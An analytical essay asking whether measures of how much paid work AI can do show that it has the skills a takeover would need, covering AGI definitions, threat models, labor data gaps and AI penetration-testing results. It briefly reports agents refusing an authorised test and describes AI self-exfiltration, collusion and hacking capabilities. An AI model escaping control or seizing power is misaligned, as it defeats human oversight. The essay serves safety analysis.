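# Dangerous AI capabilities that are already paid occupations

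## Measuring AI by paid tasks, and what a takeover would require

Some measures of AI progress are based on how much of people's paid work an AI system can do. Economists and AI companies developed them to track AI's effects on jobs and output. They also bear on safety, because some paid work uses skills that an AI would need to take power from humans. Penetration testers break into computer networks at the owner's request to find weak points before criminals do. Virologists grow and alter pathogens. Lobbyists try to influence officials, intelligence officers recruit informants, and military staff officers plan campaigns. An AI able to do nearly all paid work could presumably do these jobs too, which raises the question of how well equipped it would be for a takeover.

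A takeover here means that AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes, in a way humans cannot reverse. Researchers have published threat models, which describe how this could happen, and have named the skills it would require. Those skills make up the takeover toolkit.

### Occupations as bundles of tasks

A task is one unit of work within an occupation. For example, "document penetration test findings" is one task of a penetration tester. A task-share measure is the fraction of paid tasks that AI can do, usually with each task weighted by something such as its share of total wages. Most of these measures use tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

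Economists study automation by task because machines seldom take over a whole job at once. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules and make workers more productive at open-ended problem solving and complex communication. One job usually contains both kinds of task. Estimates of automation risk can differ greatly depending on whether researchers assess whole occupations or the tasks within them. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts one such dispute. Frey and Osborne scored 702 US occupations as wholes and estimated the share at high risk of computerization to be 47%. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the differing tasks inside those occupations, the estimate fell to between 9% and 14% across the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

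In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" and tracking progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated that access to a language model would let US workers do about 15% of all their tasks much faster at the same quality, and that software built on top of such models would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. Averaging over the tasks in an occupation gives it a score. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses these scores for 923 occupations, ranging from 0 for dishwashers to 1 for mathematicians.

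A score of 1 is a weaker claim than it looks. Eloundou and colleagues call a task "exposed" if AI would at least halve the time it takes, and a lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time is still drafting contracts. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which follows the same rule, carries an explicit warning that the index is not the share of an occupation that AI will automate. (GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, comes closer to replacement, since graders compare the AI's work with a human professional's.)

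Averaging across tasks causes its own problems. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports the objection that an average treats each task as contributing separately to output, when in many jobs the tasks form a chain or one of them is a bottleneck. This matters for security because an AI that can do nine-tenths of a burglar's work, but cannot open the lock, cannot complete the burglary.

### Three definitions of AGI

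Measuring AI against paid work has also shaped definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human ability.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not list the tasks or assign them weights or prices. Altman's *Our principles*, published in April 2026, restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not repeat the definition.

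Davidson's (2023) report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, is far more exact. It defines AGI as AI that can readily perform "~100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional". A cognitive task is any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to adapt their workflows to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. For levels short of 100%, the report weights each task by its economic value in 2020. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of that pays for human labor, so the 20% mark represents roughly $10 trillion of work a year. The report also distinguishes performing a task, which a single working copy of an AI can demonstrate, from automating it, which takes enough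 copies to replace everyone who does it now.

The most recent of the three comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). By its definition, AGI is a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", across all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the AI may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record) in 2047.

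These definitions differ in how many dangerous jobs an AI could be unable to do and still qualify. "Most" economically valuable work can mean little more than half, so an AI could meet that definition without being able to do any security, intelligence or weapons job. Davidson's 100% allows no exceptions, at least for the cognitive work in a job. The Forecasting Research Institute's "every" includes penetration testers and intelligence analysts, but its 90% rule lets the AI fail a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and those might be the dangerous ones. Because the system must be "commercially available", one that its developer keeps in-house would not count, however capable.

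Davidson and the Forecasting Research Institute also treat physical work differently. Davidson counts the thinking inside a manual job, so a plumber's cognitive tasks include taking in the sights and sounds of the problem and deciding what to do second by second. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes mainly physical occupations altogether. It isn't obvious whether a biologist who works at a laboratory bench has a mainly physical occupation.

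Other definitions don't refer to pay. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a psychological theory of human cognitive abilities to assess whether AI has them. According to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, a 1997 definition arose in discussions of international security. It described AI "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later definitions based on paid work include military work only to the extent that someone classes it as economically valuable or as an occupation.

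### What a takeover would require

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes the end state as the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity by AI systems that humans have lost control of. Three published lists of the skills that might lead there set quite different standards.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has six "superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives them with their uses:

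- intelligence amplification, with which the AI improves itself;
- strategizing, for distant goals and for overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing hardware and money, and again for escape;
- technology research, for military force and surveillance;
- economic productivity, for paying for all of it.

A skill is "super" in this scheme only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. No human professional has a superpower by that standard, so an AI that only matched a professional would not have one either. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the underlying idea that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to man with man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's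 relation to man. Listing particular skills partly answers this objection, since the link from hacking to power is easier to trace than the link from brain size to power.

Carlsmith sets a lower standard. An AI has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military and political strategy. Many smaller systems working together would qualify. Carlsmith adds two other properties, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has the first if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and the second if its picture of the world includes the effects of gaining or losing power. He acknowledges that his capability threshold is loose, since some systems above it might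 not be very threatening, and he doubts that anyone will find a threshold both necessary and sufficient for danger.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written for people who test AI models, lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a model, and its ability to tell whether people are training, testing or using it. Self-proliferation covers a model breaking out of its environment, earning money, renting computers and running further AI systems. It also includes self-exfiltration, which means copying its own weights (the numbers that define the model) to computers its developer does not control. The paper describes what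 a model with each capability could do but doesn't set a level relative to humans. A competent professional already fits several of the descriptions, so an AI that replaced such professionals would have many of the listed capabilities. It might still fall short of Carlsmith's "best humans", and would be far below Bostrom's bar.

The website TakeOverBench has tracked progress on the nine capabilities since January 2026. The Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in training the most powerful systems, run the site. They match most of the capabilities to public benchmarks, and then match sets of capabilities to four takeover scenarios: weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, self-improvement, and collusion among AIs that already hold powerful positions. The site splits weapons into chemical and biological. As of April 2026, its *Benchmarks* page gave scores of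 55% for cyber-offense and 48% for biological weapons, the latter from a virology test. It listed no benchmark for deception. The scores for persuasion, self-proliferation and chemical weapons were 13 months old, so they describe models that stronger ones have since replaced. The percentages are also hard to read as distance to a takeover. For example, the site measures political strategy with ForecastBench, which tests how well models predict events, a different skill from running a government.

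The table sets the three lists beside the labor market. A dash means that the list has no separate entry.

| Skill | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues | Paid counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Hacking | Hacking | Cyber-offense | Yes: penetration testers, military cyber operators |
| Changing minds | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Yes: lobbyists, public relations specialists, campaign consultants |
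| Deceiving people | – | – | Deception | Partly: intelligence officers who handle human sources |
| Strategy against opponents | Strategizing | Business, military and political strategy | Political strategy | Yes: military staff planners, political consultants, executives |
| Long plans with many steps | Strategizing | Agentic planning (a separate property) | Long-horizon planning | Partly: operations and project managers |
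| Research that could yield weapons | Technology research | Scientific research, engineering | Weapons acquisition | Partly: biologists and engineers do the research; few are paid to acquire weapons |
| Making money | Economic productivity | Business strategy | Part of self-proliferation | Yes: traders, fundraisers, company founders |
| Building better AI | Intelligence amplification | Scientific research, engineering | AI development | Yes: machine-learning researchers and engineers |
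| Knowing its own situation as an AI | – | Strategic awareness (a separate property) | Situational awareness | None |
| Escaping and spreading copies of itself | Part of hacking and social manipulation | – | Self-proliferation | None for the whole; hacking, earning money and running servers are paid separately |

People are already paid to use most of these dangerous capabilities, then. The two clear exceptions are skills that only an AI would have a use for, so no occupation's task list will include them. Lacking a capability need not stop an AI, though, because Shevlane and colleagues point out that it can sometimes get what it lacks from its user, hired humans or other AI systems.

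Conversely, the three lists leave out some relevant paid occupations. None has an entry for logistics, although moving people, goods and equipment is a large paid occupation and it is hard to picture anyone holding power without it. Intelligence analysis has no separate entry either. The closest entry is political strategy, for which Shevlane and colleagues give success in forecasting world affairs as an example.

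### Skill, inclination and the four premises

A model can have a dangerous skill without being inclined to misuse it. Shevlane and colleagues propose testing the two separately, with dangerous-capability evaluations for what a model can do and alignment evaluations for whether it tends to apply its abilities harmfully. Carlsmith also treats them in separate premises, one about building capable systems and others about whether those systems would seek power. Penetration testers could rob a bank's customers but almost never do. Evidence that AI can do their job, or other paid work that a takeover would require, shows that it has the skills but not how it would use them.

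Davidson makes a version of that inference. He believes that by the time AI can automate all cognitive tasks, there will very likely be AI that could permanently disempower humanity "if it wanted to". He thinks AI able to kill everyone, if misaligned, would probably come before that point. But his model does not produce these conclusions. He lists superhuman persuasion and deception among the milestones it cannot predict, though he adds that they are plausibly correlated with ones it can.

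Concluding from a high task share that AI has a takeover toolkit requires four premises. If any of them is false, the task share isn't good evidence that AI has the toolkit, though AI may still have it.

1. The coverage premise: task-share measures count the jobs that use the toolkit's skills. It is false if the measures omit those jobs, or give them so little weight that AI could score close to 100% without being able to do them.

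2. The competence premise: an AI able to replace the worker has the dangerous skill itself. It is false if an AI could satisfy the employer by doing the harmless parts of the job, or a mild version of the dangerous part. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the think tank CSIS, draws the line where a skill weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm; plenty of impressive work never does.

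3. The transfer premise: a skill that an AI shows with permission also works without permission and against resistance. It is false if the AI's success depended on access, information or cooperation that its employer supplied, or if it breaks down once people are trying to detect and stop it.

4. The combination premise: an AI with the separate skills could combine them into a takeover. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* comes close to asserting this, with the claim that takeover scenarios become possible once AIs have the capabilities listed for them. It is false if a takeover also needs something that none of the jobs contains, or if humans could break up the attempt even when every separate skill was in place.

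## How the measures count security, intelligence and military jobs

The coverage premise fits the data poorly, because task-share measures omit some of the jobs that use the toolkit's skills and give most of the others very little weight. The low weights are harder to fix than the omissions, since they would remain even if government statisticians filled every gap in their data.

All the measures use some version of this formula:

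task share = Σ(w × a) ÷ Σw

Here w is a task's weight, and a is 1 if AI can do the task and 0 if it can't. The numerator adds up the weights of the tasks AI can do, and the denominator adds up all the weights. If three tasks have weights of 50, 30 and 20, and AI can do only the first two, the task share is 80%.

To weight tasks by wages, researchers multiply the number of workers in an occupation by their average pay, then divide the result among its tasks. These weights track what employers spend. They don't depend on how much damage someone could do with the skill, which they were not designed to measure.

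### Gaps in the official data

O*NET covers professional hackers under *Penetration Testers*, which lists 22 tasks, including trying to gain access to networks, web applications and computers. But penetration testers have no wage figure of their own. Their pay figures are for a wider category, "Computer Occupations, All Other", according to *Data sources for Penetration Testers* on My Next Move, a careers site that uses O*NET data.

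O*NET also has an entry for *Intelligence Analysts*, but it mostly describes police work. Nine of its 20 tasks mention crime, criminals, gangs or law enforcement databases, and the sample job titles include "Crime Analyst" and "Police Crime and Intelligence Analyst". A few tasks, such as planning how to intercept foreign communications, would suit a national intelligence service. None of the 20 mentions a foreign government or army. None covers recruiting people to secretly give information to an intelligence service, though interviewing suspects and drawing on "confidential information sources" come close. An AI could therefore do nearly everything in this entry without showing whether it could judge a rival state's intentions.

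O*NET lists no tasks for military occupations. Its *Browse by Job Family* gives 19 military titles, from infantry to command and control center officers, but the page for one of them, *Military Officer Special and Tactical Operations Leaders, All Other*, states that the database "does not collect data on military occupations". A measure built on O*NET therefore leaves an officer who plans a campaign out of both the numerator and the denominator. It does count civilians who work for the armed forces, under their civilian occupations.

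The usual source for wages is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey, which covers about 830 occupations. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which reports the results for May 2025, the survey leaves out military occupations, most of farming, the self-employed, and owners and partners in unincorporated firms. It does count salaried officers of incorporated firms, including founders. These founders may still have little weight, because the survey measures regular pay, commissions and production bonuses but not their shares. Its federal data cover only the executive branch and the Postal Service, which excludes the staff of Congress.

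The wage survey appears to leave out intelligence agencies such as the CIA, although its technical note doesn't mention them. *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, lists three sources for the survey's executive-branch data: the Postal Service, the Tennessee Valley Authority (a government-owned power company) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). According to OPM's *Data Sources*, its records exclude the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The monthly payroll survey, a separate count of jobs by industry, has explicit exclusions. Its notes, in *All Employees, Government* on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, exclude military personnel and employees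 of the CIA, the NSA, the DIA and the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which analyzed satellite pictures.

The wage survey therefore very likely leaves these agencies out as well, though this is an inference from where the data come from, and the Bureau does not state it. The survey does sample the employers of private contractors who work for the agencies, just as it samples other employers.

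The intelligence analysts the survey does count have no separate wage figure either, because it groups them with detectives and criminal investigators. Wagedex's *Detectives and Criminal Investigators Salary*, which republishes the Bureau's numbers, lists 114,430 jobs in that category, with a mean wage of $99,430. It also lists "CIA Agent" as another name for the job, although the count probably includes no one from the CIA.

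### How GDPval chose its occupations

GDPval doesn't try to cover the whole economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how OpenAI picked the benchmark's 44 occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and assigned every occupation to the sector that employs most of its workers. Within each sector they took the five occupations with the highest total pay that were also "predominantly digital". (Retail supplied only four.)

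The same formula as above determined which occupations were digital, with "is the task digital?" in place of "can AI do it?". OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled each O*NET task as digital or not, and each task's weight was the average of O*NET's ratings of its frequency, importance and relevance. An occupation qualified if its digital share reached 60%, so one that involves spending half the week at a laboratory bench would probably not qualify.

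The paper first removes the "All Other" categories, which group occupations that have no category of their own. This cuts the list from 831 occupations to 761 and removes penetration testers. The paper's appendix still uses penetration testers to show how its weights work, adding up the scores of a task they share with information security engineers, even though both occupations belong to a category the paper excludes.

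Whether the category would otherwise have ranked in the top five depends on its sector. Its total pay was about $53 billion in May 2025. That would have easily placed it in the top five in government, where recreation workers were fifth with $11.5 billion, but not in professional, scientific and technical services, the sector that includes software developers, where the fifth-placed occupation had $109 billion.

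Ranking occupations within sectors produces other strange results. It includes concierges, whose total pay is $1.8 billion, because few occupations in real estate and leasing are both digital and large, but it excludes medical scientists, whose total pay is about $20 billion. It also includes private detectives and investigators because of their ranking in retail, presumably since shops employ so many store detectives.

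Several occupations with toolkit skills did qualify. They include buyers and purchasing agents, general and operations managers, financial and investment analysts, securities and commodities sales agents, and software developers, who share a good deal of knowledge with penetration testers. The table shows what the official data and GDPval contain for the seven job families most directly relevant to a takeover.

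| Job family | O*NET task list | Wage figure of its own | In GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Yes, 22 tasks | No; part of "Computer Occupations, All Other" | No |
| Biological research | Yes, under several occupations | Yes | No |
| Lobbying, public relations and political consulting | Public relations only | Public relations only | No |
| Intelligence analysis and handling human sources | Analysts only, and mostly police work | No; part of detectives and criminal investigators | No; private detectives come closest |
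| Military staff planning | No, titles only | No | No |
| Trading, fundraising and starting companies | Traders, analysts and fundraisers; no entry for founders | The same | Securities agents and financial analysts |
| Logistics, procurement and operations management | Yes | Yes | Purchasing agents, operations managers and shipping clerks; no logisticians |

GDPval's coverage is therefore best for jobs that acquire money and goods. It has nothing for hacking, biology, political influence or war.

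The benchmark can include an occupation but leave out the risky part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need access to personally identifiable information, proprietary software, a lot of tacit knowledge, or communication between people. Without interviews or personal data, a private detective's work is mostly paperwork. A purchasing agent who can't talk to suppliers can compare bids but not negotiate. The 220 tasks that OpenAI published also draw on only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that the paper counts, about 14%.

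GDPval's headline score weights its 44 occupations equally rather than by wages. Each supplies the same number of tasks, so each counts for 2.3% of the result. Private detectives, who earn $2.4 billion a year in total, count as much as registered nurses, who earn $323 billion. Toolkit occupations on the list therefore get more weight than their wages would give them, while those left off get none.

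### From a benchmark score to doing the job

GDPval's first results are out of date, but they help show what kind of evidence it provides. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which took an expert about seven hours each. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human's without being told which was which, typically spending over an hour on each comparison. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equaled or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own models had improved quickly. GPT-4o won outright in 12.5% of comparisons, and the later GPT-5 did so in 39.0%.

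When experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but worse than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losing work bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that was catastrophic. A consultant can tolerate such errors if a colleague checks the work before the client sees it, but a single one during an intrusion or a covert operation might end the attempt.

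GPT-5 did worse in an experiment that cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. Employers seldom write instructions as detailed as GDPval's originals.

Later scores are hard to compare with those of 2025. The company Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks with its own setup, in which models can browse the web and run commands on a computer. It ranks models against each other instead of against people, so its scores don't show how often a model would beat a human professional. On its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are around 25 points, so the three are effectively tied. The points are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and the gap between two ratings predicts how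 often one model beats the other. Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, and on the usual Elo formula Opus 5.5's lead of 266 points means it should produce better work than DeepSeek's model about 82% of the time.

Two other tests come closer to actual employment. One is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025), which gives AI agents real, paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, while the best GDPval score that year was nearly 48%. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval use different tasks and judges, but a gap that wide suggests that matching a professional on a well-specified document was much easier than delivering a project a client would accept.

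The gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports Remote Labor Index scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On GDPval-AA, Fable 5.2 is slightly behind Opus 5.5. So two models nearly level on one measure of paid work can differ by a factor of two on another, which is a reason not to read either number as *the* share of work AI can do.

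The research group Epoch AI used a stricter test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own staff's work, using the standard it expects of employees. None met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

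Epoch's staff do research and analysis, so the result doesn't apply directly to hacking or procurement. But it does limit what a high task share can prove, because an AI could get most of the marks for every task in an occupation and still not be good enough for an employer to keep using it. For safety purposes, work that falls short of an employer's standard may still be good enough for a criminal or an AI trying to take power.

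### First example: a penetration tester who can't break in

O*NET rates the importance of each task in an occupation from 0 to 100. For penetration testers, the highest rating of all, 96, goes to documenting findings. Writing audit reports gets 90. Across the 22 tasks the ratings add up to 1,746. Five of the tasks involve breaking in, or building the means to do it:

- identifying weaknesses by means of penetration tests (94)
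- developing penetration testing processes, for example for wireless networks (84)
- trying to gain access to networks, web applications or computers (84)
- developing and running tests that copy known attackers' techniques (77)
- developing infiltration tests that exploit weaknesses in devices (71)

These come to 410 points, or 23% of the total. An AI that could do only the other 17 tasks could audit systems against a checklist, follow hacking news, write reports, update company policy and prepare presentations, but it couldn't break into any system. Weighted by the importance ratings, its task share would be 1,336 ÷ 1,746, or 77%.

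Weighting the tasks by their ratings barely affects this result. The ratings all lie between 58 and 96, so no task dominates, and a simple count of five tasks out of 22 also gives 23%. The result depends much more on which tasks count as dangerous. If only the attempt to gain access and the infiltration tests that exploit device weaknesses count, the dangerous share falls to 155 points, or 9%. If studying attackers, their methods and their tools also counts, four tasks are added to the original five and the share rises to 44%. O*NET's wording is too vague to settle which tasks count, since "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests" might mean taking over a bank's servers, or running a standard scanner and reading the output.

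Under the narrow version, an AI that failed only the two most aggressive tasks would still do 20 of the 22 tasks (91%), enough to pass the Forecasting Research Institute's 90% rule.

A reasonable objection is that the formula doesn't reflect how much a job can depend on one skill. A client hires a penetration tester to find out whether an attacker could get in, so a report by someone who never tried to get in is worth much less than 77% of the fee. An employer would quickly notice that the skill was missing.

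### Second example: everything except the seven families

The wage survey for May 2025 counted 155,495,730 jobs with mean pay of $69,770, or about $10.85 trillion in total. The next table estimates how much of that goes to the seven job families. Each figure is the number of jobs times mean pay, except the one for securities agents, which is GDPval's 2024 total of $52 billion.

| Job family | Wage categories included | Total pay ($ billion) | Share of all pay |
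|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | All of "Computer Occupations, All Other" | 53 | 0.5% |
| Biological research | Biochemists, microbiologists, other biological scientists, medical scientists, biological technicians | 37 | 0.3% |
| Lobbying, public relations and political consulting | Public relations specialists and managers | 36 | 0.3% |
| Intelligence analysis and handling human sources | All detectives and criminal investigators | 11 | 0.1% |
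| Military staff planning | None | 0 | 0% |
| Trading, fundraising and starting companies | Securities agents, financial and investment analysts, fundraisers and their managers | 108 | 1.0% |
| Logistics, procurement and operations management | Logisticians, purchasing agents and managers, transportation and storage managers | 104 | 1.0% |
| Total | | 350 | 3.2% |

These jobs account for 3.2% of the task share, so an AI that could do every other job in the survey but none of these would score 96.8%.

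The biggest judgment call is whether to count general and operations managers. There are 3.5 million of them, in every kind of business, and their pay totals $473 billion, more than all the categories in the table combined. Including them raises the seven families' share to 7.6%, so an AI that can do none of the seven could still score 92.4%. Counting only hacking, biology, intelligence and military planning lowers the share to 0.9%, so an AI with none of those skills could score 99.1%.

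Some of these figures are too high, since most people in the computer category are not penetration testers and most detectives are not intelligence analysts. Others are too low because of the gaps described above. Filling those gaps would add little to the share of all pay. If the survey added a million military personnel at the average wage, they would make up about 0.6% of all pay, and only a small minority of them would be planning campaigns. The share is also small if wages are ignored and every category counts equally. The table uses 17 of the survey's roughly 830 categories, so the seven families would have a share of about 2%.

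An AI with exactly these gaps seems unlikely to arise by accident. To score 96.8% it would have to match software developers, whose pay alone comes to $250 billion, along with chemists, physicians, lawyers and sales managers. An AI that good at software would surely be able to find security flaws, and one that good at chemistry and medicine would know a great deal of biology. The arithmetic therefore refutes the coverage premise logically, but it doesn't make it likely that an AI with a very high task share would lack the toolkit. The reason to expect such an AI to have the toolkit is that skills are correlated, and the measure itself adds almost nothing. That reason is weakest for the jobs least like other paid work, such as recruiting human sources or planning a campaign against an enemy.

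A company could also create the gaps deliberately, by training its model to refuse requests about intrusion or pathogens. Anyone testing the public version would record those tasks as failures. The model might still have the skill, and the company's own staff, or anyone who found a way around the refusals, could use it.

The AI with a score of 3.2% is the more worrying of the two because it could do professional work in all seven families. Yet it would fall far short of Davidson's 20% mark, and economists looking for effects on employment might see none. A low task share therefore doesn't show that AI lacks these skills.

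Publishing scores by occupation would avoid much of this problem, because readers would not have to guess what differences an average hides. Patwardhan and colleagues did this for the 44 occupations in GDPval and found large differences, with some occupations near parity and others where every model did badly. GDPval has no scores for penetration testers, microbiologists, lobbyists or staff officers, so the evidence for those jobs has to come from tests of their skills and from what AI systems have done in practice.

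## Penetration testing and breaking into computer systems

A penetration test is a hired attack on a client's computer systems. The client and the tester first agree on a scope, which sets out the machines the tester may attack and the methods that are off limits. Criminal intruders do much the same work without that agreement. Vulnerability researchers study a product, such as a web browser, rather than one client's network. They look for flaws its makers don't know about (zero-days) and may write programs that take advantage of them (exploits). Defenders install fixes, watch for break-ins and remove intruders.

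An intruder needs nearly every stage of a penetration test. Testers map the network, look for weaknesses, break into a first machine, use what they find there to reach others, and get at protected data. Only the written report is of no use to a criminal, although O*NET rates documenting findings as the most important task in the job. Testers also have the client's cooperation, which intruders lack. The client won't call the police and often gives the tester an account to start from.

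The competence premise may well hold for this job, since a client would soon notice if a tester couldn't break in. It is harder to judge how good AI is at the job now, and whether tests of its ability are a good guide to how it would perform in an attack that someone is trying to stop.

### A trial against human professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and an account with a student's permissions, and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The AI agents were six existing ones and ARTEMIS, which the researchers built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns jobs to any number of sub-agents, and a separate module checks their findings before submission.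 One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mix of supervising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

The researchers scored each participant by adding up two numbers for every flaw found:

total score = Σ(T + W)

W is the flaw's severity, from 1 for a point of information to 8 for a critical flaw. T is technical complexity, which depends on D, the difficulty of detecting the flaw, and E, the difficulty of exploiting it. T is D + E if the tester exploited the flaw, and D − 0.2E if the tester only confirmed that it was there. A participant who found flaws but never exploited them would therefore have scored badly, so this score tests the dangerous part of the job better than a count of finished reports would.

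| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
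| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed-model ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and would also have come second if scored on severity alone. The other three agents found nothing. One stalled early, and two refused the task, although ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models without any refusals.

ARTEMIS made more false claims than the humans. Eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid, while ARTEMIS once reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the humans found. But it got into an older server that the humans gave up on because their browsers wouldn't load the page. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude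 that it had more trouble noticing weaknesses than exploiting them.

Some of these faults matter less to an intruder than to a client. A client pays for a reliable list, and every false entry wastes time. An intruder needs only one route that works, and wrong guesses do little harm if nobody notices them. Other faults matter more to an intruder. ARTEMIS usually reported a flaw and moved on, which is fine for a tester counting findings, but a thief would need to do what the best humans tended to do and use the flaw to get deeper into the network.

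ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour in the GPT-5 version, which came seventh, and $59 an hour in the version that came second. The paper compares the $18 figure with $60 an hour for a professional.

The sample was small, and ten hours is short for a job that usually takes one to two weeks. A more serious limitation is that, although the network was real, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked.

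### Simulated networks

The models in that trial are now well over a year old. More recent results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for attack practice. One range, The Last Ones, requires the attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

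Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organizations in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's first tests. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and was the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Neither range had active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

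AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete without human direction. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports AISI's December 2025 estimate that this length was doubling every eight months. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* gives a later estimate of about five months.

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range's designers planted no route in, so a model has to find one that nobody intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models started without login credentials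 and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

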